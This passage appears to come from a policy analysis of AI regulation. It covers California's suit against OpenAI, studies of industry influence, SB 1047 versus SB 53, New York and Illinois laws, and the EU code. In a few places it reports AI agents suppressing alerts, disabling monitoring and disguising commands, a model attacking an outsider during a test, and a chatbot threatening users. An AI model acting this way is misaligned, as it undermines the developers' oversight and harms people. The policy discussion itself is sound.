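OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Anthropic's disclosures support his claim about other laboratories, but they don't settle whether OpenAI took reasonable care, since several companies can be careless at once.

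Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Bonta cites its October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. A developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer. Air accident law reduces this problem by keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, though lawyers can still use the underlying facts. AI developers have no such protection, and giving it to them would make sense only if they also had to report their accidents.

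The case had barely begun by early December. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, and the court had not yet ruled on either argument. If the suit goes ahead, the state will be able to demand internal documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath, including about the safeguards that METR had agreed not to examine.

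## Four studies of industry influence on AI policy

Unlike California in its lawsuit, researchers who study the AI industry's influence on policy can't demand internal documents, so they rely on interviews, news articles and public records. The studies described here, all published since 2024, give a good picture of how companies try to influence AI policy. None of them proves regulatory capture, in which an industry deliberately bends regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

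### Seventeen interviews

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, most of them in the United States. Kevin Wei conducted the interviews in January and February 2024. The experts came from Congress, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

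Wei showed each expert a list of mechanisms, or ways an industry can influence policy, and asked which mattered most for AI. The published list has 15.

| Type | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy, such as lobbying and testimony; procedural obstruction, such as stalling a committee |
| Incentives | Donations, gifts and bribes; private threats; the revolving door, in which people move between government and industry jobs |
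| Information | Agenda-setting; information management, or choosing what officials find out; information overload |
| Culture | Officials' preference for the views of their own group, of people they know, and of people with high status |
| Intermediaries | Influence on academics, on the media, on private auditors and standards bodies, and on public opinion |

The three cultural mechanisms come from Kwak's work on bank regulators, and information overload comes from Wagner's on environmental rules.

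Experts mentioned agenda-setting most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Agenda-setting means influencing which problems officials discuss and which solutions they consider. In 2023, for example, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, and leading developers made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. One expert thought such announcements largely set the agenda for regulation, presumably because lawmakers then start from what the companies already do. Wei and colleagues point out that such self-regulation can also do good.

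Advocacy came up in 13 interviews. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023. Industry had hired 85 per cent of them.

Nine interviews covered information management. OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, at a time when other developers still normally released some of the information it withheld. But OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons, so this example doesn't show that it was trying to keep regulators uninformed.

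Status capture and media capture each came up in seven interviews. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the *New York Times*' coverage of AI that illustrates both. Representatives of technology companies supplied 67 per cent of the quotations and civil society groups 6 per cent. The newspaper also tended to present people from industry as experts and people from civil society as sceptics. However, companies may be quoted more simply because they make most of the news, and two of Wei's interviewees said news outlets can be very hostile to the industry.

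### Research money and government jobs

Academic capture, which came up in ten interviews, works through research funding and computing power. Companies pay for university laboratories and research centres, and academics who study large models often need a company's computers. This can steer research towards questions useful to the company. Companies can do this without changing anyone's mind, by endowing professorships for academics who already agree with them or putting those academics on advisory boards.

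One of the experts was once with a small group of critics of corporate influence at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and asked how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind. A large share had. Birhane and colleagues list FAccT and another conference, AIES, among the events that large technology companies sponsor. They published their own study at FAccT, and Wei and colleagues published theirs at AIES. Sponsorship evidently doesn't stop these conferences from publishing harsh criticism of the sponsors, but this doesn't show what researchers decided not to study.

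The most concrete examples involve people who left government for technology companies. Cédric O, a former French digital minister known as a critic of the technology industry, became an adviser to and shareholder in the French developer Mistral. He then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from requirements in the EU AI Act. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, left for a policy job at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI.

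Companies also help pay for technical staff in congressional offices. A former congressional staffer told Wei that extra expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. That might be because the staff favour the industry, or because they can spot a rule that wouldn't work.

The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in early 2024. Some expected it to matter more once governments had rules to enforce, because companies would want to hire the people who had written them.

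Carpenter and Moss discuss a similar case from telecommunications, in which a commissioner cast a pivotal vote for industry-friendly decisions and took a senior job at a regulated company just over a year later. They think capture is plausible in this case but unproven. They compare such evidence to neighbours having heard a murder victim arguing with his son a few days before the killing, which would give the police good reason to investigate the son but wouldn't be enough to convict him.

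### What the interview counts mean

The count for a mechanism is the number of interviews in which an expert called it important. It doesn't measure how often companies use the mechanism or how well it works. The sample was small and not random, and Wei prompted the experts with a list. But the experts knew the policy process well, and some had seen it from the inside, so their agreement on agenda-setting and advocacy is some evidence that these mechanisms are important.

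Most of them did not think American AI policy was already captured, although very little of it existed at the time. The majority worried that rules would be too weak or that there would be none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. One, an economist, thought regulatory barriers hardly matter in a business where a training run can cost a billion dollars. Another said AI companies weren't yet trying to build such barriers because they hadn't turned their products into a successful business, a reason that is now out of date.

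### A hundred news articles

Birhane and colleagues worked from news reports. They divided 27 mechanisms into five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations
- conflicting involvement, such as the revolving door and officials who own shares in companies they oversee
- market influence, such as a dominant company setting standards for everyone else
- elusion of law, which includes breaking existing laws and misinterpreting them
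- discourse and epistemic influence, which includes hype, research funding and playing down risks.

Two people read each of 100 articles and marked every mechanism they saw, for a total of 249 instances. The most common category was discourse and epistemic influence, followed by elusion of law. About half of the articles also contained an argument that served to justify the industry's conduct. The most frequent argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, followed by appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about falling behind in an AI race. Arguments about competitiveness appeared in 12.

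These rankings depend heavily on which articles the researchers read, and they used two sets that look very different. They drew 25 articles at random from a collection of 100 that members of their expert group had shared with each other. They took another 75 from a Google News search covering three periods around international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. The search returned 24,629 results. The researchers kept only Reuters articles, filtered them by words in the title, picked out the relevant ones by hand and took a sample.

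| | 25 articles from the experts' collection | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles with lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles with the revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with complaints about red tape | 28% | 11% |

Lobbying is surely more common than the Reuters column suggests, because it mostly happens out of sight and news agencies seldom write about it. The design also affected the rankings. Ten of the 27 mechanisms belong to discourse and epistemic influence, so annotators had more ways to find that category than any other. The title filter let through articles with "antitrust" or the name of a big technology company, which probably raised the number of reported violations of competition law.

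The annotators also found the categories hard to apply. Working separately, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. For example, only one of them read Mistral's partnership with a German defence company as economic coercion of the German government. They settled such differences by discussion, and in this case dropped the label.

A bigger problem is that the researchers call all 27 items "capture mechanisms". A company that trains a model on copyrighted books without permission may have broken the law, but it hasn't necessarily influenced any regulator. Lobbying may also fail, or the company may be right. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure how far capture occurs or what causes it. Yet they conclude that their findings show its breadth and depth, and that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. Their counts can't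 support those conclusions. The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist for investigating a particular law.

### 2,664 public comments

Wagner's theory of information capture predicts that when an agency invites public comments on a proposed rule, well-funded companies will overwhelm it with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in AI policy.

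They collected comments on 40 federal dockets from ten agencies. A docket is the public file for a proposed rule or a request for information. After removing short comments, duplicates and files they couldn't read, they had 2,664 comments. They then used an AI model to find every source the commenters cited, and compared groups with a statistical model that holds comment length constant. The last column below multiplies each group's rate by the 4.0 citations that the statistical model predicts for a business comment of typical length.

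| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Expected citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Businesses supplied less evidence than any other kind of organisation, and they mostly cited websites. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone produce information capture. This is consistent with Wei's interviews, in which only one expert brought up information overload.

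This is useful evidence against the simplest version of Wagner's theory, but holding length constant removes part of what Wagner was worried about. An agency has to read the whole comment, however densely the writer cites sources. In the statistical model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by

2^1.26 ≈ 2.4

which is also the gap between universities and businesses. A business that wrote twice as much as a university would therefore be expected to cite about as many sources. Businesses also submitted more of the comments than any other group, 709 of them. And the researchers left out extra attachments such as appended reports, which they had good reason to do, but which a company could use to overwhelm an agency.

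Citations are an imperfect measure of information. The most valuable information a frontier developer could give an agency might be an unpublished test result, which has no source to cite. Trade associations also complicate the comparison, because they often speak for businesses and cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did. Businesses may leave the formal argument to their associations.

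Tran and colleagues also checked how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. More than half did so at least once, but 38 commenters accounted for 55 per cent of these citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. If self-citation narrows the evidence that regulators see, civil society organisations and universities contribute to this as well as industry.

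The study's data don't cover private meetings, phone calls, campaign donations or dinners. According to Wei and colleagues, many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private, so their published comments may be a poor guide to what they ask for. Tran and colleagues also could not test whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the dockets never led to one. Even an agency's reply to a comment doesn't show that the comment changed the rule. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

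### Senators who agree with companies

Industry can also influence policy through testimony to Congress, which the comment files don't include. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses often claimed that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies need freedom to build it in line with American values. Senators often accepted these claims.

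Some of the parallels are striking. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems couldn't. At the next hearing Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without saying that current systems couldn't do it.

But similar words don't show who influenced whom. To illustrate the claim about inevitability, Leach quotes an Nvidia executive who told the third hearing that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, made one of the largest claims about benefits, a value of at least $14 quadrillion. Senators may have picked up some of these ideas from companies, but many people outside the industry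 held them too.

Companies can also use safety as an argument against regulation. Tran and colleagues cite *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), in which Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that technical claims about safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. This is another example of agenda-setting, and Anthropic's scaling policy could be a case of it. A voluntary standard may be better than nothing when there is no law, but it becomes more suspicious if a company cites it as a reason not to pass a law.

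### From influence to capture

The table shows how far each study meets the three parts of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

| Study | What was the public interest? | Did policy move away from it? | Did industry deliberately cause the move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | The experts named 14 different goals | Most experts did not think American policy was captured | Many accounts of deliberate influence, with no measure of its effect |
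| Birhane and colleagues | Protective regulation, which polls show people want | Some examples, but no measurement | News reports of influence, with no test of cause |
| Tran and colleagues | Not defined | No outcome to measure | Public comments only |
| Leach | Reducing the present harms of AI | No law to measure | Testimony, and senators with similar views |

The studies contribute most to the last column, by documenting that companies act, often deliberately, but they provide much less evidence on whether those actions changed anything. Cédric O's lobbying was deliberate and Mistral was the obvious beneficiary, but the AI Act still regulates general-purpose models, so the lobbying can't have got Mistral everything it wanted.

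The public interest is hard to identify for a different reason, which is that the goals of regulation conflict. Experts in 15 of Wei's 17 interviews named preventing harm as a goal, but experts also named innovation, competitiveness, privacy and legal certainty. If a company persuades a legislature to drop a reporting duty, one expert may see a loss of transparency and another a sensible saving. A poll in which most people want stronger AI laws doesn't show whether that duty was worth keeping.

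Evidence of influence is a reason to look for capture, but it doesn't prove capture, because the same evidence would exist if companies had lobbied and lost, or had talked lawmakers out of a bad rule. The lack of proof doesn't rule out capture either, since most of what would prove it is private.

Better data would make a real test possible. Suppose a bill has 40 clauses and companies ask lawmakers to weaken 20 of them. Lawmakers then weaken 12 of those 20, but only 3 of the other 20. The difference is

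12/20 − 3/20 = 45 percentage points

or nine clauses, which is a first estimate of what the lobbying achieved. The estimate would be too high if companies had objected mainly to badly drafted clauses that lawmakers would have fixed anyway. It would be too low if companies had kept other clauses out of the first draft. One of Wei's experts thought that this early stage may be the most important, because it decides what the law looks like. Somebody would still have to show that the public was worse off without the nine clauses.

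To do this for a real law, researchers would need every dated draft, including those from before the bill became public. They would also need a record of who asked for each change and when, the reasons lawmakers gave each other at the time, and an estimate of each change's costs and benefits from someone with no stake in it. American lobbying disclosures list the issues a lobbyist worked on and the money involved, but not what the lobbyist asked for. Researchers can get some of the missing information through freedom of information requests, as campaigners in Brussels have done with the AI Act, but the US federal law on such requests doesn't cover Congress.

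## California's frontier AI laws from veto to enactment

California has published part of the record that researchers would need to test its frontier AI laws for regulatory capture. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have made frontier developers take precautions against catastrophes and let the state sue them if they didn't. A year later Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish what they do about such risks.

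### The two bills compared

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed SB 53 shortly before it passed and called it much narrower than its predecessor.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models cost over $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train | Those whose models took more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
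| Before release | Adopt a safety plan before training, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down | No duty |
| Audits | An outside audit every year | No duty |
| Liability | The state could sue over a failure to take reasonable care | The state can sue over missing or misleading documents, unreported incidents or a breach of the company's own framework |
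| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who report violations or unreasonable risks | Protection for employees who work on safety risks |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Both bills concerned only extreme harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

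SB 1047 would have held developers to an outside standard of reasonable care, whereas SB 53 holds each company to its own framework. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, secures its models and uses outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of these. A company can therefore comply fully with a weak framework but be fined for falling short of an ambitious one. A company may also change its framework, as Anthropic did with its threshold for novel biological weapons, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

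SB 53's fines are much smaller than SB 1047's. For a model that took $1 billion of compute to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, less than a day's revenue for the smallest company that can be fined. Frontier developers with annual revenue below $500 million have some duties under SB 53, but these fines don't apply to them.

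SB 53 is easier to enforce than SB 1047 in one respect, because the state can seek a fine when a developer fails to publish a required report, even if nobody was hurt. SB 1047's large fines would have required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Otherwise, the state could mostly have asked a court to order a change, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Guide to SB 1047*.

### What lawmakers removed, and who had asked

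Wiener had weakened SB 1047 before the veto. On 15 August 2024, in response to industry advice, he dropped both a proposed state agency called the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury for false statements (Bustamante). Anthropic had asked for no new agency and for no fines before a harm occurred. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and what the company had suggested. It thought the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, but wasn't certain.

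Other companies still objected. OpenAI argued that AI regulation should be left to the federal government and that the bill created an uncertain legal environment, while Meta said it threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development (ThePrint). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and asked for a veto.

Some changes came from outside industry. In 2024 the Assembly's privacy committee proposed its own amendments, including outside audits starting in 2028 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection). After the veto, Newsom asked three academic leaders to convene a working group, and SB 53's provisions on incident reporting and reports on new models came largely from that group's recommendations.

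The best evidence that lobbying weakened SB 53 is a set of amendments dated 5 September 2025, after the working group had reported. They made 13 kinds of change, which the committee said were meant "to address opposition concerns". The table shows some of them.

| | Before the amendments | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | From 2030 | None |
| Revenue at which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
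| Largest fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| Changes to who is covered | The attorney general could make them | A state department can recommend them to the legislature |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Some public disclosure | Confidential summaries sent to the state |

All nine opponents on the committee's list were business groups. Three of them, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, thanked Wiener for the recent amendments and asked for more. They wanted 60 days to correct violations before any fine, and fewer reports on models that companies use internally.

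The removal of audits comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than anything in the four studies of industry influence. The working group had included independent checks in its view of the public interest, and lawmakers took the bill's audit requirement out to satisfy opponents who were all from industry. But the committee didn't record which group asked for which change, and Newsom's office may have asked for some of them. The working group hadn't endorsed any bill, and nobody has shown that audits from 2030 would have been worth their cost. If this was capture, it was weak capture, since the public is probably still better off with the law than without it.

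The law doesn't look like an attempt to shut out rivals, since its higher revenue limit spared small companies. The three trade groups complained about this, arguing that a small developer can build a dangerous model, and gave DeepSeek as an example. Their point is reasonable, and the working group had made it too, but extending the law to small developers would also have suited the large companies the trade groups represent.

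### Was SB 1047 badly drawn?

Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for the veto. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. It would also have applied strict standards to large models regardless of how people used them, even for basic tasks.

Both objections apply to the law he signed a year later. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, puts its main duties on large companies, and takes no account of how risky a model's use is. Supporters of the vetoed bill could reasonably conclude that these weren't the real reasons for the veto. A kinder explanation is that a badly placed threshold does less damage when the duty is to publish a report than when it is to hold back a product.

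Some critics outside the large AI companies made stronger arguments. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and AI company founder, wrote in August 2024 that the bill would punish developers for what others did with their models and discourage them from releasing models openly. The shutdown duty threatened open models less than her argument suggests, because it applied only to models a company directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

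Li's objection about modified models was stronger. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible for the result only after using 3 × 10^25 operations. That is almost as much compute as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B from scratch, and ordinary fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of it. A company that released a covered model openly would therefore have stayed responsible for nearly every altered version. It only had to take reasonable care, but nobody knew what a court would consider reasonable for a developer that can't recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it. One could reply that the original developer created the dangerous ability, and that a company unable to control a model after release should be more careful about releasing it.

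In Congress, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) were also unconvinced by the August amendments. They credited Wiener with making the bill more flexible but still saw "substantial problems". In *Letter to CA state leadership*, by contrast, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and pointed out that no developer would need a government agency's permission to train a model.

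The veto alone is therefore poor evidence of capture. Companies lobbied for it and welcomed it, but people with different interests also opposed the bill, and some of their objections were good. The bill was too vague about reasonable care. But lawmakers could have fixed the rule on modified models without giving up audits and liability.

### How much evidence should a law need?

Newsom also wrote that a California law must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Much of the later argument was about what that standard requires when the feared harm hasn't happened yet.

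In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), 17 researchers, including Li, proposed that governments require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting "highly committal" policy. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) opposed this in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, arguing that the available evidence is biased. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many of them have worked for the industry or taken money from it. A high standard of evidence therefore lets a company delay regulation by withholding information.

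Casper and colleagues describe how tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. The comparison shows that such calls can be insincere, but it doesn't show that these ones are. They also report that five of the 17 researchers, including a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI companies, had industry positions that the article didn't disclose. A note later added to the article acknowledged that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without specifying which. Readers should have had that information, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

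Casper and colleagues base their own proposal on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what a developer may do with a model, for example by banning a release, while process regulation governs how the developer goes about it, for example by requiring a risk assessment or an incident report. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules now, because process rules produce evidence.

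A simple calculation supports part of this. Suppose a catastrophe would cost *H*, a rule removes a share *r* of the risk, and the rule costs *C*. The rule is worth having if the probability of the catastrophe without it is greater than

*C* ÷ (*r* × *H*)

With invented figures and a catastrophe that costs $100 billion:

| Rule | Cost | Share of risk removed | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
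| Publish safety reports | $10 million | 1% | 1% |
| Delay risky releases | $5 billion | 50% | 10% |

Justifying the reporting rule takes much weaker evidence, but the difference in evidence is smaller than the difference in cost, because cheaper rules tend to do less. If the reports removed only 0.1 per cent of the risk, justifying them would also require a probability of 10 per cent. Casper and colleagues call the burden of extra paperwork practically negligible next to the risks from AI, which is probably true but doesn't show that the paperwork would help. The calculation leaves out the value of what regulators learn from the reports, which is the main reason for requiring them.

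Newsom's working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report argues that policymakers should use evidence from simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries, as well as from harms that have already occurred. It notes that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. It also cites tobacco and oil companies that hid what their own research showed.

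The report also lists what researchers had learned since the veto. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning level for cyberattacks, and Anthropic had added protections to Opus 4. Most of this information came from the developers' own publications. That supports the report's case for disclosure, but it also supports Casper and colleagues' worry, because California would have known much less if the companies had not published it.

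*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), published in *Science* by the same 17 researchers and three leaders of the California report, argues that evidence should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. By then the two camps largely agreed on process rules. Casper and colleagues listed 15 goals for such rules, including outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and the California report recommended all three. The remaining dispute is whether a rule like SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases needs stronger evidence than anyone has. Waiting for that evidence is defensible, but only if someone is gathering it in the meantime.

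### How disclosure is meant to produce evidence

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to gather evidence for future regulation. A developer publishes its capability thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. When it releases a model, it summarises its risk assessments, so outsiders can compare the results with the thresholds. If a serious incident follows, the developer reports it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and officials can check whether the assessments missed the danger. Each year the office summarises the incidents for the legislature, which can use the findings to write better rules.

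The main attraction of incident reporting in such a fast-changing field is that lawmakers don't have to guess problems in advance. Suppose three developers rated the risk of agents disabling their monitoring as low, and all three later reported that it had happened. Lawmakers would then have new grounds to require a particular safeguard or an independent assessment.

The working group's motto was "trust but verify", and SB 53 is weak on verification. Bommasani and colleagues warn that disclosure alone is often insufficient. They recommend legal protection for outside researchers, because developers' terms of service often forbid safety testing and researchers fear bans or lawsuits. SB 53 provides none. It prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Without an audit, the state may never learn that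 a statement was false.

Whistleblowers could fill some of that gap. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Other employees can report violations under California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. The September amendments removed contractors from the protections, so the law doesn't protect outside testers, who may be well placed to notice a false claim.

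Many people don't report incidents even when they are required to, as with bad reactions to vaccines. The working group suggested combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents. The group also suggested starting with a narrow definition of an incident, so that serious reports wouldn't get lost among trivial ones.

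SB 53's definition is very narrow indeed. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- theft of a model's parameters, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

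The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the last category could cover it. OpenAI's agents disguised some of their commands, but the examples METR found were small experiments, and OpenAI could argue that they didn't show a higher risk of catastrophe. Mythos 5's attack on a software developer during the British test probably wouldn't count either, because the model deceived an outsider, not Anthropic. If a thief copied a frontier model's parameters, the company wouldn't have to report it under the first category until somebody got hurt.

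Lawmakers had narrowed some of these categories in September 2025 to incidents that caused harm. This spares companies from reporting some false alarms, but it defeats much of the purpose of reporting, since the most useful reports would be about near misses. The 15-day deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and Anthropic took about three months to discover one of its own break-ins.

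### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still under debate. That version required reports within 72 hours and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. But New York's governor can ask for changes before signing a bill, as MultiState (2025) noted while the act awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision.

Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendments the following March. The amendments brought most of the text into line with SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the same kind of rule California had dropped. New York kept the 72-hour deadline and added an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.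 The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois then adopted the audit requirement that California had removed. Its law, SB 315, requires developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year, the first such duty in the United States (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)). The Illinois House passed it unanimously. The duty to audit and publish a framework begins in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine).

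AI safety advocates and companies both backed the Illinois bill, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. This is surprising, since California had dropped audits less than a year earlier to satisfy industry opponents. Different companies may have been involved, or companies may have come to prefer similar laws in several states to a patchwork. The audit is also fairly mild. It checks whether a company follows its own framework (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026)), so a company that promises very little could pass. Still, the audit would give outsiders a reason to believe that the company kept its promises, which SB 53 doesn't.

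CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) found that across American states, the strictest bills failed and modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The three laws follow this pattern. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. This looks like the agenda-setting that Wei's interviewees described. Writing existing practices into law also has a benefit, because a company under commercial pressure can no longer quietly drop them.

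### What the laws have produced so far

Only SB 53 has been in force long enough to have a record, and by December 2026 it covered less than a year. The most visible result is the published frameworks, including one that Anthropic wrote for the law and released in December 2025, shortly before it took effect. But the legislature had found that the major developers already published such documents voluntarily, and a developer can meet the duty to report on each model with the system card it would probably have published anyway. SB 53 mainly adds to these practices by making it illegal for developers to violate their own frameworks.

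The public doesn't know how many incidents developers have reported. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the first official summary, due in January 2027, will contain only anonymised totals. So few companies are above the compute threshold that officials may have to leave out a lot to avoid identifying one. A total of two or three incidents would be hard to learn from, and a total of zero would be even harder to interpret, because it could mean that the models were safe, that the law defined incidents too narrowly, or that developers hadn't looked for them.

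The best-known complaint came in February 2026 from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53. It accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had rated the model highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group said the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI hadn't applied. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that it had complied with the law. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

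Outsiders could make this complaint because the framework was public, which let them compare OpenAI's promise with its release. But the promise was vague, which gave OpenAI a defence, and the company may rewrite the passage. Only the attorney general can sue for a fine, and no court is known to have imposed one under SB 53. When California sued OpenAI in November, it relied mainly on older law.

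## The European Union's code for general-purpose models

Under California's SB 53, each company writes its own safety framework and then has to follow it. The European Union's AI Act instead sets the same duties for every developer whose model poses a systemic risk. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act gives few details of how to do this. It doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much, because nobody knew the answers when lawmakers finished it in 2024.

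They left those details to a code of practice for general-purpose models and to technical standards for high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Both the code and the standards are voluntary. A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. One that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must convince the European Commission in some other way.

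This is a sensible response to missing knowledge, because experts can revise a code much faster than legislators can amend a statute. But it also moves important decisions into a process that the regulated companies take part in, and those companies can then refuse to sign the code.

### The campaign of 2023

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 for binding duties on all "foundation models", an earlier name for roughly the same models.

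Two European start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, were among the most visible opponents. They argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the models themselves, and that heavy obligations would stop Europe from producing a rival to OpenAI. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct instead, at first without sanctions. American companies wanted something similar. *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, drew on internal documents to argue that these companies had privileged access to senior officials in the last stage of the negotiations.

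Cédric O, the former French minister who lobbied for Mistral, helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. He and Mistral's chief executive both sat on a committee that advised the French government on generative AI.

In December 2023, after 36 hours of talks, negotiators agreed on light duties for most general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with systemic risk. Corporate Europe Observatory considers this a severe dilution of the Parliament's text. The agreed text was weaker, but the duties were still binding, so the three governments had lost their main argument. Two months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which weakened the case that it had been defending Europe's technological independence.

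### Who drafted the code

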